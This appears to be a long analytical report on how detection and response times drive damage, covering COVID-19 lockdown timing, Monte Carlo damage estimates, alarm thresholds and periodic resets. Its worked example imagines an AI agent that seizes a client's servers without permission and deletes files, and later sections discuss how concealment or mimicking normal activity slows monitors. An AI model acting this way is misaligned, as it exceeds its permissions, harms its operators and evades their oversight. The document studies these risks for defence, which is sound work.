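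Finding an unknown virus requires sequencing all the genetic material in a sample and picking out what does not belong. *METAGENE-1* (2025) describes an early test of an AI model for this purpose. The test used 5,000 short sequences each from ordinary environmental samples, mouse DNA, human DNA and random letters, and flagged any sequence that the model predicted badly. This clearly separated the ordinary samples from the other three groups. The result is encouraging, but a new virus may be harder to flag because it may resemble known viruses much more closely than mouse DNA does. The test also did not measure how many people would have to be infected before a sample contained enough of the virus to flag, so it does not provide a detection time.

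Suppose a sequencing system can flag a new virus once 0.1% of a city of a million people have been infected, and the laboratory takes a week to report. If infections double every four days from a single case, detection takes 47 days, by which time about 3,400 people have caught the disease. Alert doctors who notice the outbreak after 1,000 infections would detect it a week sooner. Sequencing would help more against a disease with mild or late symptoms, which doctors might miss until far more people were infected.

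Sequencing samples from patients also involves a delay. Jijón and colleagues estimate that the Alpha variant of COVID-19 spread in Britain for about 30 days (range 10 to 60) in 2020 before anyone took the first sample now known to contain it. The sequenced samples represented about 0.5% of Alpha infections. Sewage from aircraft can reveal which variants passengers are bringing from other countries, and the 2023 review reports proposals for a worldwide monitoring network. Such a network would mainly help destination countries, because an outbreak usually has to be sizeable before an infected person boards a sampled flight.

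### What acting a week earlier would have saved

Researchers have estimated the harm caused by delay by modeling the first wave of COVID-19 with earlier restrictions. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, found that confirmed cases in England at first grew by about 21% a day. Growth slowed to about 6% a day after the government recommended social distancing in mid-March 2020, and cases fell by about 4% a day once the lockdown that began a week later took effect. In their model, introducing both measures a week earlier would have reduced confirmed cases by 74% and deaths by about 34,000 up to 1 June, and shortened the lockdown needed from 69 days to 35.

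Nearly all of the 74% follows from the first growth rate. At 21% a day, cases multiply by 3.8 in a week, so removing one such week leaves about 26% of them. Infections also fall much more slowly than they rise. If an outbreak switched directly from growing by 21% a day to shrinking by 4% a day, the cases after the peak would total 24 times the peak day's number, and the cases before it about five times. A response that takes effect when the outbreak is half as large therefore also halves the number of cases during the long decline.

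Other models give different estimates of the harm that earlier action would have prevented. For the United States, Arnold and colleagues cite an estimate by Pei and colleagues that acting one week earlier would have prevented 57% of reported infections and 54% of reported deaths by 3 May 2020, and that acting two weeks earlier would have prevented 89% of both. According to Johns Hopkins, that model used county-level case reports and movement data. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) estimates that earlier action would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England up to 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48%.

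The last column of the table shows how fast infections would have to double for the shift alone to produce each result.

| Place and measure | Shift | Total divided by | Doubling time that would produce this |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, cases | 10 days | 8.6 | 3.2 days |
| Germany, cases | 5 days | At least 3 | 3.2 days or less |
| England, confirmed cases | 7 days | 3.9 | 3.6 days |
| United States, reported infections | 7 days | 2.3 | 5.8 days |
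| England, deaths | 7 days | 1.9 | 7.4 days |

The two English results differ by a factor of two, even though both models shifted the same measures by one week. A multiplier of 3.4 per week of delay is near the upper part of this range, so an analyst who uses it should also try 2.

The Office for Statistics Regulation, the British statistics watchdog, objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that the Inquiry's summary overstated the certainty of its figure by saying that modelling had "established" it. The watchdog also confirmed with Neil Ferguson, whose team at Imperial College London did the modelling, that the model had brought forward the voluntary measures as well as the lockdown, whereas the summary credited the saving to the lockdown alone. In his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definite, but maintained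 that the rest of the evidence supported locking down a week earlier.

The second objection lowers the estimate considerably. At Arnold and colleagues' growth rates, moving only the lockdown a week earlier would have removed a week of 6% daily growth rather than 21%, cutting cases by about a third instead of three-quarters. Much of the estimated reduction came from moving the voluntary measures earlier, because they were introduced when the outbreak was growing fastest.

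Some critics reject the method more broadly. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson argue that the Inquiry treated speculative modelling as historical fact, according to Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. Simmons, writing in the Spectator, points out that people were already taking precautions before the lockdown, and argues that cases had peaked by then. Arnold and colleagues' data can't settle when infections peaked, because confirmed cases began to fall between 3 and 7 April, 10 to 14 days after the lockdown began, and infections might take about that long to appear in hospital tests. But the point about precautions is a good one, because a model that moves every change in behaviour a week earlier assumes that people would have been equally cautious when fewer of them had seen anybody fall ill. If they would have been less cautious,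 the true saving was smaller than the model's estimate.

Real-world evidence that timing matters is weaker than the models suggest it should be. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that the date of an order in the United States changed the time cases took to peak by only about one day, although cases took much longer to peak in places that acted especially late. Time to peak is a poor measure of harm, since a small outbreak and a large one can peak on the same day. A co-author of Chan's study also acknowledged in MDedge that there was no proof yet that faster detection improved outcomes.

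A faster alert may come too late to contain an outbreak even if it reduces the number of infections. In the 2009 swine flu pandemic, quicker testing of California samples could have brought the global alert forward by about a week, to 18 April. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* concludes that the virus had already spread throughout Mexico and the United States by then, and that containing it worldwide was unlikely.

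### Applying the estimates to a deliberate release

Kluberg and colleagues excluded bioterrorism and laboratory accidents, so their medians measure how quickly health systems notice natural outbreaks and are only indirect evidence of how quickly they would notice a deliberate one. The arithmetic of doubling still applies to a deliberate release, as do the delays in diagnosis, reporting and political decisions, but three other inputs need to change.

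First, the outbreak may not start from one case. If it starts from k cases covered by the same surveillance system, detection takes d × log₂(N/k) days, because fewer doublings remain. If the cases are in places that do not share information, infections in each place have to reach the threshold separately. Suppose an outbreak starts with one case in each of four cities, infections double every four days, and detection needs 1,000 infections. Health authorities that pool their reports notice after about 32 days, with 1,000 infections in total. Authorities that track only their own city notice after about 40 days, with 4,000 in total. Pooled reports would also show the same unusual illness in unconnected places, which might raise the alarm well before the total reached 1,000.

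Estimates should also give little weight to the chance that the outbreak dies out on its own. Most natural introductions of a virus like COVID-19 may die out before anyone notices them, but a release in several places is less likely to die out in all of them. Simultaneous outbreaks would also have to share investigators and laboratories, so response times from single outbreaks probably underestimate how long the response would take.

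Finally, suspicion of an attack could lead governments to act sooner than they would against an ordinary outbreak, but they could also lose time arguing about who was responsible, as the players did in RAND's exercise. Isolating patients and tracing their contacts work the same way whoever caused the outbreak, so these measures can go ahead while police and AI developers look for the source. They need to find it quickly if more releases are possible.

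For a new respiratory disease, 30 to 60 days is a defensible range for detection, with 40 as a central estimate. A disease that doctors recognise on sight, in a country with good surveillance, might take a week or less. Response time is less certain. The 7-1-7 target allows eight days from detection to the end of the early response, while Wuhan closed about four weeks after the discovery of the first cluster. One to four weeks until strong measures begin is a reasonable range, though countries that hesitate could take longer. If infections double every four days, responding in four weeks instead of one makes the outbreak 38 times as large, so uncertainty about response time can matter more than uncertainty about how many infections occur before detection.

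## Combining the inputs into a damage estimate

A damage estimate should give a range of outcomes, because the typical outcome can be far below the average. In the worked example, half of the simulated attacks cost less than $6.2 million, but the average cost is $77 million.

### The scenario and its inputs

Suppose a software company uses an AI agent to maintain the computers of a manufacturer with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue. The agent falls behind on its work. Without permission, it takes over some of the manufacturer's servers for extra computing power and deletes files to make room. Those servers handled orders and deliveries, so production slows or stops.

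The measured time runs from the agent's first use of a server without permission until it can no longer act on any of the manufacturer's machines. The agent takes all the servers it needs within minutes and then takes no more, so a constant damage rate is a reasonable choice. The deleted files are fixed damage because nobody could have reacted in time to save them. Production lost while staff rebuild the servers is tail damage. The estimate covers losses to the manufacturer and its suppliers if the attack happens, but not how likely the attack is.

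An analyst should say whether each input was measured at the organisation, borrowed from other incidents, or judged from someone's opinion. None of the inputs here is measured, because the manufacturer is invented, but a real manufacturer could measure what an hour of lost production costs. Each 90% range leaves a 5% chance that the true value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above it.

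| Input | 90% range | Middle value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage rate | $3,000 to $3 million an hour | $95,000 an hour | Borrowed |
| Exposure time | 4 to 200 hours | 28 hours | Borrowed |
| Damage curve | Constant rate | – | Judged |
| Fixed damage | $100,000 to $1 million | $316,000 | Judged |
| Tail damage, as a multiple of damage during exposure | 0.25 to 4 | 1 | Judged |
| Damage cap | – | $2.5 billion | Borrowed |

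The top of the damage-rate range comes from the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which cost the British economy about $2.5 billion (Hallam, 2025, *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*). Production stopped for five weeks, so the average was about $3 million an hour. The $2.5 billion total is also the damage cap. The bottom of the range comes from the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which puts the median reported loss from a security incident between 2015 and 2024 at $603,000, or about $3,000 an hour over 200 hours.

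Four hours of exposure allows one hour to notice the attack and three to stop it, while 200 hours allows three days to notice it and just over five days to stop it. These times are within the ranges estimated earlier for an overt attack by an AI on its operator's own computers. The middle value of 28 hours is somewhat cautious. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) followed 15 organisations as they improved their security, and the median time to detect and respond to an incident fell from 19 hours to 14.

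### Drawing thousands of attacks

Monte Carlo simulation can combine these ranges by generating thousands of hypothetical attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to estimate the yearly harm from nine kinds of cyberattack in which criminals or governments use AI.

For each invented attack, the computer picks a random number z from a standard bell curve for every input that has a range, and sets

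input = middle value × e^(σz)

where σ = ln(top of range / bottom of range) / 3.29. The 3.29 is there because 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, on either side. The results for each input follow a lognormal distribution. One draw might give a damage rate of $775,000 an hour and an exposure time of 15.6 hours, which makes $12.1 million. If the tail multiple is 1.5 and the fixed damage $300,000, the attack costs $30.5 million in total. After many such draws, the results settle at these values:

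| | Without a damage cap | With a cap of $2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $6.2 million | $6.2 million |
| Mean | $120 million | $77 million |
| 95th percentile | $330 million | $330 million |

The mean is so much higher than the median because the inputs multiply. A draw is about as likely to be ten times the median as a tenth of it, but the high draw adds $56 million to the median damage while the low draw subtracts only $5.6 million, so the high draws pull the mean up. For a lognormal distribution, the mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median. Uncertainty about the damage rate alone raises the mean to about nine times the median, and uncertainty about exposure time doubles it again.

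Without the cap, only 0.7% of the simulated attacks cost more than $2.5 billion, but they account for half of the mean. The mean therefore depends heavily on a judgement about the worst possible case, while the median and the 95th percentile hardly depend on it. The uncapped mean also converges slowly, with a standard error of about 7% even after 100,000 draws. For a decision, the chance that damage exceeds some large amount may be more useful. Here, about one attack in eight costs more than $100 million.

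Real losses have a similar shape. In Cyentia Institute's data, the mean is $14 million, 23 times the median, and the 95th percentile is $32 million. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) fitted a lognormal curve to another set of losses and found a mean that was about 160 times the median and higher than 90% of losses. For companies with more than $10 billion in revenue, Cyentia Institute gives a median of $2.2 million and a 95th percentile of $266 million. The example's 95th percentile is only a little higher, but its median is almost three times as high. Some of that gap is expected, because the public records behind the data often leave out indirect losses and the example includes losses to suppliers. The rest may mean that the example's middle damage rate is too high.

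### Testing whether time is the main driver

At a constant rate, the variances of the logarithms of the damage rate and the exposure time add up, provided the two are independent. The damage rate in the example is uncertain by a factor of 1,000 and exposure time by a factor of 50, so time's share is

(ln 50)² / ((ln 50)² + (ln 1,000)²) = 15.3 / 63.0 ≈ 24%

The damage rate causes the other 76%. Adding tail damage changes time's share by less than one percentage point.

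Damage still depends just as strongly on time, but an analyst who wants a narrower estimate should first learn more about the damage rate. A manufacturer might be able to estimate the cost of an hour's stoppage from its own accounts, with the high figure only 10 times the low one. Uncertainty about time would then account for 74% of the uncertainty in the damage estimate.

Larger models provide little evidence on whether detection and containment time drives the damage. Murray and colleagues found that none of their four inputs (the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per attack) accounted for the uncertainty by itself, but they treated damage per attack as a single quantity, without separating the damage rate from the time.

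The answer changes if the agent runs copies of itself on the servers it takes over, and each copy takes over more servers. Suppose the damage rate starts at $95,000 an hour and doubles every 12 hours. Between hour 4 and hour 200, the rate rises about 80,000-fold. Total damage rises even more, about 400,000-fold, from $427,000 to $171 billion, because little damage accumulates in the first 4 hours. That increase is much larger than the thousandfold uncertainty about the starting rate.

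A total of $171 billion is not believable for one manufacturer. With the $2.5 billion cap, damage stops growing after about 127 hours, and the range due to time shrinks from 400,000-fold to about 5,900-fold. Time is still the larger source of uncertainty, but the cap also matters a great deal because about one attack in ten lasts long enough to reach it, and those attacks add more than $250 million to the mean. An attack of 28 hours, the middle value, does only $6.8 million of damage.

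### Why average times mislead

Multiplying the damage rate by the mean exposure time works only if the rate is constant. If the rate rises during an attack, an attack that lasts twice as long as average does more than twice the damage of an average-length one, and the damage avoided in shorter attacks does not offset the excess.

Suppose the defenders have the same chance of stopping the attack in every hour, however long it has already run. Call this stopping rate μ. Exposure time then has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/μ hours, and the chance that the attack is still running after t hours is e^(−μt). If the damage rate starts at r0 and grows at rate g, the mean damage is

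∫₀^∞ r0 e^(gt) e^(−μt) dt = r0/(μ − g)

The growth factor e^(gt) makes each later hour more damaging, while e^(−μt) makes it less likely that the attack lasts that long. If the stopping rate μ is higher than the growth rate g, each later hour adds less to the mean damage, and the mean is finite. Once g reaches μ, the later hours' contributions no longer shrink, and the mean is infinite.

For a 12-hour doubling time, g is 0.058 per hour, so the mean becomes infinite when the average exposure time reaches 17.3 hours. The table assumes a starting rate of $100,000 an hour.

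| Mean exposure time | Damage if every attack lasted exactly that long | Mean damage, no cap | Mean damage, capped at $2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | $1.4 million | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
| 15 hours | $2.4 million | $11 million | $7.6 million |
| 18 hours | $3.2 million | No finite value | $15 million |

Increasing the mean exposure from 10 hours to 15 raises the uncapped mean damage almost fivefold. At a mean of 18 hours, half of all attacks still do less than $1.8 million of damage, so a record of a few dozen attacks could look quite harmless. In a simulation, the average damage would jump with each exceptionally long attack and never converge, however many attacks were simulated.

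Large losses follow a power law. Damage exceeds a large amount x only if the attack lasts longer than roughly ln(x)/g hours, and the chance of that is proportional to x^(−μ/g). For a mean exposure of 18 hours, the exponent μ/g is 0.96, so attacks that do ten times the damage are only about nine times as rare. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) gives the general version of this argument, in which two exponential relationships combine to produce a power law.

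The mechanism also appears in disease data. Beare and Toda (2020), in *On the emergence of a power law*, looked at confirmed COVID-19 cases in 2,121 US counties at the end of March 2020. Cases had grown by about 18% a day on average, but the outbreaks had started on different dates. They calculated a power-law exponent of 0.936 from the growth rates and ages of the outbreaks, close to the 0.930 they measured directly from the largest county totals.

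Cyber losses have even heavier tails, with exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 according to studies cited in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024). Differences in exposure time could explain these tails, but other mechanisms produce the same pattern. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found an exponent of about 0.7 for the number of personal identities lost per incident and attributed it to the sizes of the organisations, a few of which are enormous and have far more to lose. A heavy tail is therefore not evidence that exposure time is the main driver of damage, though it is a good reason to distrust any average.

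The constant stopping rate is also a simplification. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) uses similar mathematics to model an AI agent that a monitor may stop at each attempt, and notes that concealment lowers the monitor's stopping rate. If an attacker hid well enough to halve the rate in the first row of the table, the mean exposure would rise from 10 hours to 20, and the mean damage would go from $2.4 million to infinite. Nobody can yet estimate such rates from published tests, because none of the 102 agent-safety evaluations that Bouke audited reported all the necessary data.

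Defenders may also become less likely to stop an attack as it goes on, since the attacks that survive the first days are the ones they find hardest to detect. The lognormal distribution used for exposure time in the worked example has this property in its upper range. Combined with unlimited exponential growth, it gives infinite mean damage at any growth rate. An analyst who combines the two has to set a cap, and should show how much the mean changes with the cap.

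### When the damage rate and the time are linked

So far the simulation has drawn the damage rate and the exposure time independently, so it includes attacks that stop every factory for eight days but go unnoticed for the first three. Such attacks must be rare, because an attack that does a lot of harm per hour is usually noticed sooner, and an attacker that wants to stay hidden has to do less harm. For example, the traffic that crashed OpenAI's server in early July 2026 led responders to the agents' administrator access. The typical spy in Mandiant's cases, by contrast, stayed hidden far longer than the typical intruder.

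Let ρ be the correlation between the logarithms of the damage rate and the exposure time. The variance of the logarithm of damage becomes

σ² = σ_r² + σ_t² + 2ρσ_rσ_t

where σ_r is 2.10 for the damage rate and σ_t is 1.19 for exposure time. The effect on the damage done during exposure, before adding fixed and tail damage or applying a cap, is large.

| Correlation | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
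|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | $2.7 million | $14 million | $54 million |
| 0 | $2.7 million | $49 million | $142 million |
| +0.5 | $2.7 million | $172 million | $308 million |

The median stays the same, but the mean varies by a factor of 12. A negative correlation is the more natural assumption for most attacks, but the correlation could be positive if one cause raises both inputs. For example, a company with poor security may give an intruder access to more machines and also take longer to find it, and a very capable AI might do more harm per hour while disabling the monitors. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI attacks, so an analyst should run the simulation with several values. When experts supply the ranges, an analyst can also follow Murray and colleagues, who took all the inputs for each draw from the same expert so that one expert's high guess for one input was not combined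 with another's low guess for the next.

Correlation can also hide the effect of time in records of past attacks. With a correlation of −0.5, exposure time would account for less than 1% of the variation in the logarithm of damage, because the long attacks would mostly be mild. Ending any one of those attacks in half the time would still have halved the damage it did while active, but a researcher who plotted losses against duration would see almost no pattern and might wrongly conclude that speed does not matter. To measure the effect of time, the researcher would have to compare attacks of the same severity that defenders stopped at different speeds.

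### Signs of a bad estimate

Some faults are visible in the estimate itself, before anyone checks the data behind it.

- It gives a mean without a median, or does not say how much of the mean comes from the rarest outcomes.
- It uses the average exposure time in a formula for exponential growth, or has no cap on that growth.
- It multiplies the worst values of all the inputs and calls the result a 95th percentile. In the example, $3 million an hour for 200 hours is $600 million. Only about one attack in 80 would do that much damage during exposure, not one in 20.
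- It counts a loss twice. The example is open to this criticism, because Jaguar Land Rover's $2.5 billion includes the cost of a recovery that analysts expected to last until January 2026, according to *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025), and the simulation then adds tail damage on top. Halving the top of the damage-rate range would cut the mean damage rate by more than half.
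- It does not allow values outside the stated ranges. If the damage rate and exposure time could never leave their 90% ranges, and were equally likely to fall anywhere within them on a logarithmic scale, the mean damage during exposure would be $22 million instead of $49 million. The median would not change, so it would give no warning.
- It treats experts' ranges as if they were measurements. In the study by Murray and colleagues, some of the nine experts widened their ranges when their best guess was far from the group's, and others hardly did. Language models playing the part of experts gave estimates up to 70% lower than the humans' for quantities such as the number of attackers.
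- Its robustness test is much narrower than its uncertainty. Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, simulated incidents like the one at Hugging Face and varied every coefficient by up to 25%. Combining several kinds of security control gave the lowest risk in all 300 trials, which is good support for that ranking within their model. It is much weaker support for the 2.5% chance of an incident that the model gives when controls are weak, since every input was an assumption. The nearest laboratory result they found was 0.14%, about 18 times lower.

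## Calculating what a faster response saves

If defenders stop an attack an hour sooner, they avoid the damage the attacker would have done in its last hour. People often value the hour by dividing total damage by total hours, which can give a very different answer. Total damage D is the sum of the damage rate r(t) over the exposure time T, so the effect of a small change in exposure time is

dD/dT = r(T)

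which is the damage rate at the moment the attack ends. The table applies this to 48-hour attacks that start at $1 million an hour. In the last three, the damage rate doubles every six hours until any cap applies.

| Damage curve | Total damage | Average per hour | Saved by stopping at 47 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | $48 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Exponential, no cap | $2.2 billion | $46 million | $242 million |
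| Exponential, rate capped at $32 million an hour | $844 million | $18 million | $32 million |
| Exponential, total capped at $1 billion | $1 billion | $21 million | Nothing |

The sensitivity coefficient for exposure time is the final damage rate divided by the average damage rate. In the uncapped exponential attack the coefficient is 5.6, so an analyst who uses the average rate underestimates how much damage a slightly faster response prevents by a factor of more than five.

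For larger cuts in response time, an analyst has to add up the savings from each hour removed, because each hour may save a different amount. Ending the uncapped attack six hours sooner saves about $1.1 billion, less than the $1.45 billion found by multiplying the last hour's $242 million by six. Savings also depended on growth in the COVID-19 models, where a week's delay did the most harm while infections were rising fastest.

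Fixed damage raises an attack's average loss per hour but not the amount saved by stopping it an hour sooner. The $200 million attack described earlier, which includes wiped data and repair losses, averages $5 million an hour over 40 hours. Stopping it an hour sooner saves only $2 million, or $4.25 million if the repair losses grow in proportion to exposure time.

### IBM's $1,100 an hour

IBM put the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million in 2026, or $1,100 an hour, without showing how it calculated the hourly figure. Dividing $4.99 million by the 183 days that organisations took to identify a breach gives $1,136 an hour, which IBM probably rounded down. Dividing by the full 247 days until containment gives $842. Using only the 183 days is hard to justify, because the total includes costs that arise later, such as notifying customers, legal fees and lost business. Both results are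 averages, so neither measures how much an organisation would save by stopping a breach an hour sooner.

A comparison of short and long breaches comes closer to that value. Breaches that lasted less than 200 days cost $4.32 million on average and longer ones cost $5.65 million, according to SecureWorld. The overall average of $4.99 million is halfway between the two, so about half the breaches must have been in each group. The breaches lasted 247 days on average. Since the shorter group averaged at most 200 days, the longer group must have averaged at least 294, which is at least 94 days more. The $1.33 million difference in cost therefore comes to at most about $590 an hour.

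That is the most an hour could be worth if delay caused the whole difference and cost rose steadily with time. The true gap in days between the groups is probably wider. If the shorter breaches averaged 100 days, then the longer ones averaged 394 and an hour was worth about $190. At that rate, the 247 days would account for only $1.1 million of the $4.99 million, and an average breach would have cost $3.9 million however quickly the organisation acted.

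Even these lower figures assume that delay caused the extra cost, and the published comparison does not match short breaches with similar long ones. A breach that reaches more machines takes longer to investigate and costs more to clean up, even if each day of delay costs nothing. IBM's announcement of the study (2026) nevertheless quotes one of its vice presidents saying that a long gap between discovering a problem and fixing it "shows up directly in breach costs". SecureWorld attributes the difference between the two groups almost entirely to speed, describing them as the same kind of breach in the same industries.

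The kind of breach can affect both how long it lasts and how much it costs. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), breaches by malicious insiders lasted 260 days and cost $4.92 million on average, while those caused by insiders' mistakes lasted 213 days and cost $3.62 million. The gap is better explained by malicious employees hiding what they are doing and choosing what to steal than by time, which would put the cost of each extra hour at more than $1,150. The same calculation gives an even higher figure for healthcare, about $3,300 per extra hour, because its breaches lasted 38 days longer than the average and cost $3 million more. The yearly averages also don't support a simple link between duration and cost, since the average duration fell from 287 days to 258 between 2021 and 2024 while the average cost rose from $4.24 million to $4.88 million.

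Part of the relation may come from how IBM measures cost. The total includes the investigation itself, which costs more when it takes longer. Interviewees also estimate many of the costs, and they may guess higher for a breach they remember as a year-long ordeal. The 2025 report acknowledges that it left out variables that might explain its results, and that its sample does not support margins of error. It also excluded breaches of more than 113,620 records, so it is a poor guide to very large attacks.

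The same problem affects IBM's case for buying security tools. The heavy users of AI and automation, which contained breaches 65 days faster than non-users, had average costs of $4 million, against $5.93 million for non-users, according to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026). At no more than $590 an hour, the 65 days could explain at most about $920,000 of the $1.93 million difference, so more than half of it must have another cause.

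A faster response may still reduce damage. The comparison could even understate how much it saves if organisations notice their most damaging breaches sooner than others.

### What worms show about response time

In a simulation, researchers can change the response time and keep everything else the same. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues simulated the Code Red worm spreading among 360,000 vulnerable machines and varied how long the defences took to react. Their reaction time included noticing the worm, warning every participating machine and switching on the defence, so it is close to exposure time. They measured how many machines the worm had infected after 24 hours and reported the level that 95% of the simulated outbreaks stayed below.

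"Internet Quarantine" compared two defences against a simulated outbreak of the Code Red worm. Address blacklisting blocked each infected machine separately, and had to start within 20 minutes to keep infections below 1%. Content filtering blocked any traffic that carried the worm's code, so one warning protected against every copy, and defenders had about two hours to meet the same target. Defenders against an AI system with many copies face a similar choice. Closing the flaw that all the copies use will usually allow more time than blocking the copies one by one.

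The content filtering results show how much the value of an hour can vary. A reaction time of four hours limited Code Red to about half the machines. For a worm ten times as fast, a reaction time of 18 minutes limited infections to 10%. Times in this model shrink in proportion to the worm's speed, so limiting Code Red to 10% would take a reaction time of about three hours.

| Faster reaction | Machines protected by the saved hour |
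|---|---|
| 2 hours to 1 | Fewer than 3,600 |
| 4 hours to 3 | About 144,000 |
| 8 hours to 7 | Almost none, because the worm has already infected nearly all of them |

Each cut in reaction time saves many machines only once the reaction time is below about five hours. An organisation that went from eight hours to seven would see no benefit and might conclude that speed does not matter.

Speed also has little value if the defence leaves gaps. Filters at the 100 largest internet networks covered more than 98% of the routes between vulnerable machines. Against a worm ten times as fast as Code Red, even an instant response could not keep infections below 18%, because the worm spread along the unprotected routes. When half of all customer networks installed filters instead, even Code Red infected more than 10% of the machines. Defenders in that position would gain more from extending the filters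 than from switching them on sooner.

These results come from a simulation in which the worm could not change tactics when defenders blocked it. But the fast and slow responses faced the same worm, so the comparison isolates the effect of time, which IBM's comparison cannot do.

The WannaCry outbreak of May 2017 ended when one person cut off the spread. The worm encrypted the files on Windows computers and demanded a ransom, but first it tried to contact an unregistered web address and shut itself down if the address answered. On 12 May, a little over seven hours after the outbreak began, the British security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address for about $10. New copies that could reach it then stopped before doing any damage. By the usual estimates, WannaCry had infected 200,000 or more computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals.

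The kill switch prevented further damage but did nothing for computers whose files WannaCry had already encrypted. Hutchins triggered it by accident when he registered the address to track the worm. Within two days a variant appeared that checked a different address, which another researcher registered. Nobody can say how many more computers the original would have infected, because no comparable outbreak ran without a kill switch. WannaCry is therefore good evidence that a single action can end a global attack within hours, but it does not show how much damage each hour saved prevented.

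### The price of false alarms

Defenders can detect attacks sooner by setting their alarms to go off on weaker evidence, but they will then respond to more false alarms. Quickest-detection theory, the branch of statistics that studies this trade-off, measures how often false alarms occur by the average time γ between them. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a tutorial, traces the central result to Gary Lorden. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts his 1971 proof that a method called CUSUM has close to the shortest possible detection delay when false alarms are rare.

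A CUSUM detector keeps a running score. Each reading raises the score if it looks more like an attack than normal activity, and lowers it if the reverse is true, though the score never falls below zero. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold. During an attack the score rises by an average of I per hour, where I measures how much information about the attack each hour provides. During normal activity, chance alone takes the score up to a threshold of ln γ roughly once every γ hours. The average delay is therefore about

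ln γ / I

hours. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that start making things up, explains the formula in the same way: the detector has to collect ln γ units of evidence before it may stop.

Suppose I is 0.5 per hour, meaning that a typical hour of readings during an attack is about 1.65 times as likely under an attack as in normal operation. With one false alarm a year, γ is 8,760 hours and the delay is about 18 hours. With one false alarm a month, γ is 730 hours and the delay is about 13 hours. Accepting 11 more false alarms a year therefore saves about five hours per attack. These delays assume one reading an hour, but in this formula a different interval would shift both by the same amount and leave the saving unchanged.

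Because of the logarithm, each further hour cut from the delay adds more false alarms than the last. Cutting the delay from 13 hours to about six would mean a false alarm every day. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a false alarm costs and how much damage a real attack would do.

Let C be the cost of a false alarm, ν the number of attacks per hour and r a constant damage rate. False alarms cost an average of C/γ an hour, and damage before detection costs νr ln γ / I. The total is

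C/γ + νr ln γ / I

A larger γ reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives

−C/γ² + νr/(Iγ) = 0

and therefore

γ = C × I / (ν × r)

Suppose a false alarm costs $50,000, an attack does $2 million of damage an hour, and the organisation expects one attack every five years (43,800 hours). The best γ is 50,000 × 0.5 × 43,800 / 2,000,000, which is about 548 hours, or 23 days.

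| Time between false alarms | Average delay | False alarms, per year | Damage before detection, per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 18.2 hours | $50,000 | $7.26 million | $7.31 million |
| 1 month | 13.2 hours | $600,000 | $5.27 million | $5.87 million |
| 23 days | 12.6 hours | $800,000 | $5.04 million | $5.84 million |
| 1 week | 10.2 hours | $2.6 million | $4.10 million | $6.7 million |
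| 1 day | 6.4 hours | $18.3 million | $2.54 million | $20.8 million |

The total changes little between one week and one month, so the organisation does not need to find the best setting exactly. This helps because nobody knows how often rogue AI attacks will happen. If attacks were a tenth as frequent, the best γ would be ten times as long, but the delay would increase by only 4.6 hours.

The best setting is different if damage grows. If the $2 million an hour doubles every six hours, the growth rate g is 0.1155 and the best setting becomes approximately

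γ = (C × I / (ν × r0))^(I/(I + g))

where r0 is the starting rate. In the example this is 168 hours, so the organisation should accept a false alarm every week instead of every 23 days. If containment takes another ten hours, during which the damage goes on growing, each hour of earlier detection is worth about three times as much and the best γ falls to about 66 hours. Both figures assume that every attack goes unnoticed for exactly the average delay. Some attacks will take longer, and under exponential growth those do most of the damage, so alarms should be somewhat more sensitive still.

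The formula treats every false alarm as equally costly, however many came before it, but people who have dealt with several may take the next alarm less seriously. In June 2026, during an evaluation where security alerts were to be expected, OpenAI's staff let a run continue after a genuine alert. An alarm that sounds every week could therefore give an earlier alert but make people slower to act on it.

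An attacker can also lower I by behaving more like an ordinary user. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) starts from the same delay formula to study such an attacker. For a fixed rate of false alarms, halving I doubles the delay.

### Resets that need no detection

Defenders can limit exposure even to attacks they haven't noticed by regularly restoring their systems to a clean state. *FLIPIT* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2012) models this as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for a shared resource, such as a server or a password. Either can take control at any time by making a move, and neither can see who is in control without making one. Each tries to maximise a score that rises with time in control and falls with each move.

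Suppose the defender resets a server every δ0 days and the attacker breaks in every δ1 days, with unrelated timing. If the defender moves at least as often, the attacker controls the server for a fraction

δ0 / (2δ1)

of the time. A break-in is equally likely at any point between two resets, so it lasts half the interval on average. With daily resets and a break-in every ten days, the attacker is in control 5% of the time, even if nobody ever detects an intrusion. Against an intruder that would otherwise stay for 122 days, a weekly reset cuts the average stay to three and a half.

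If the server is reset often enough, the attacker does best to give up. On average, an attacker controls the server for at most half of each interval between resets, so attacking isn't worthwhile when that much control is worth less than the resources needed to break in. If those resources are worth as much as five days of control, resetting more often than every ten days is enough.

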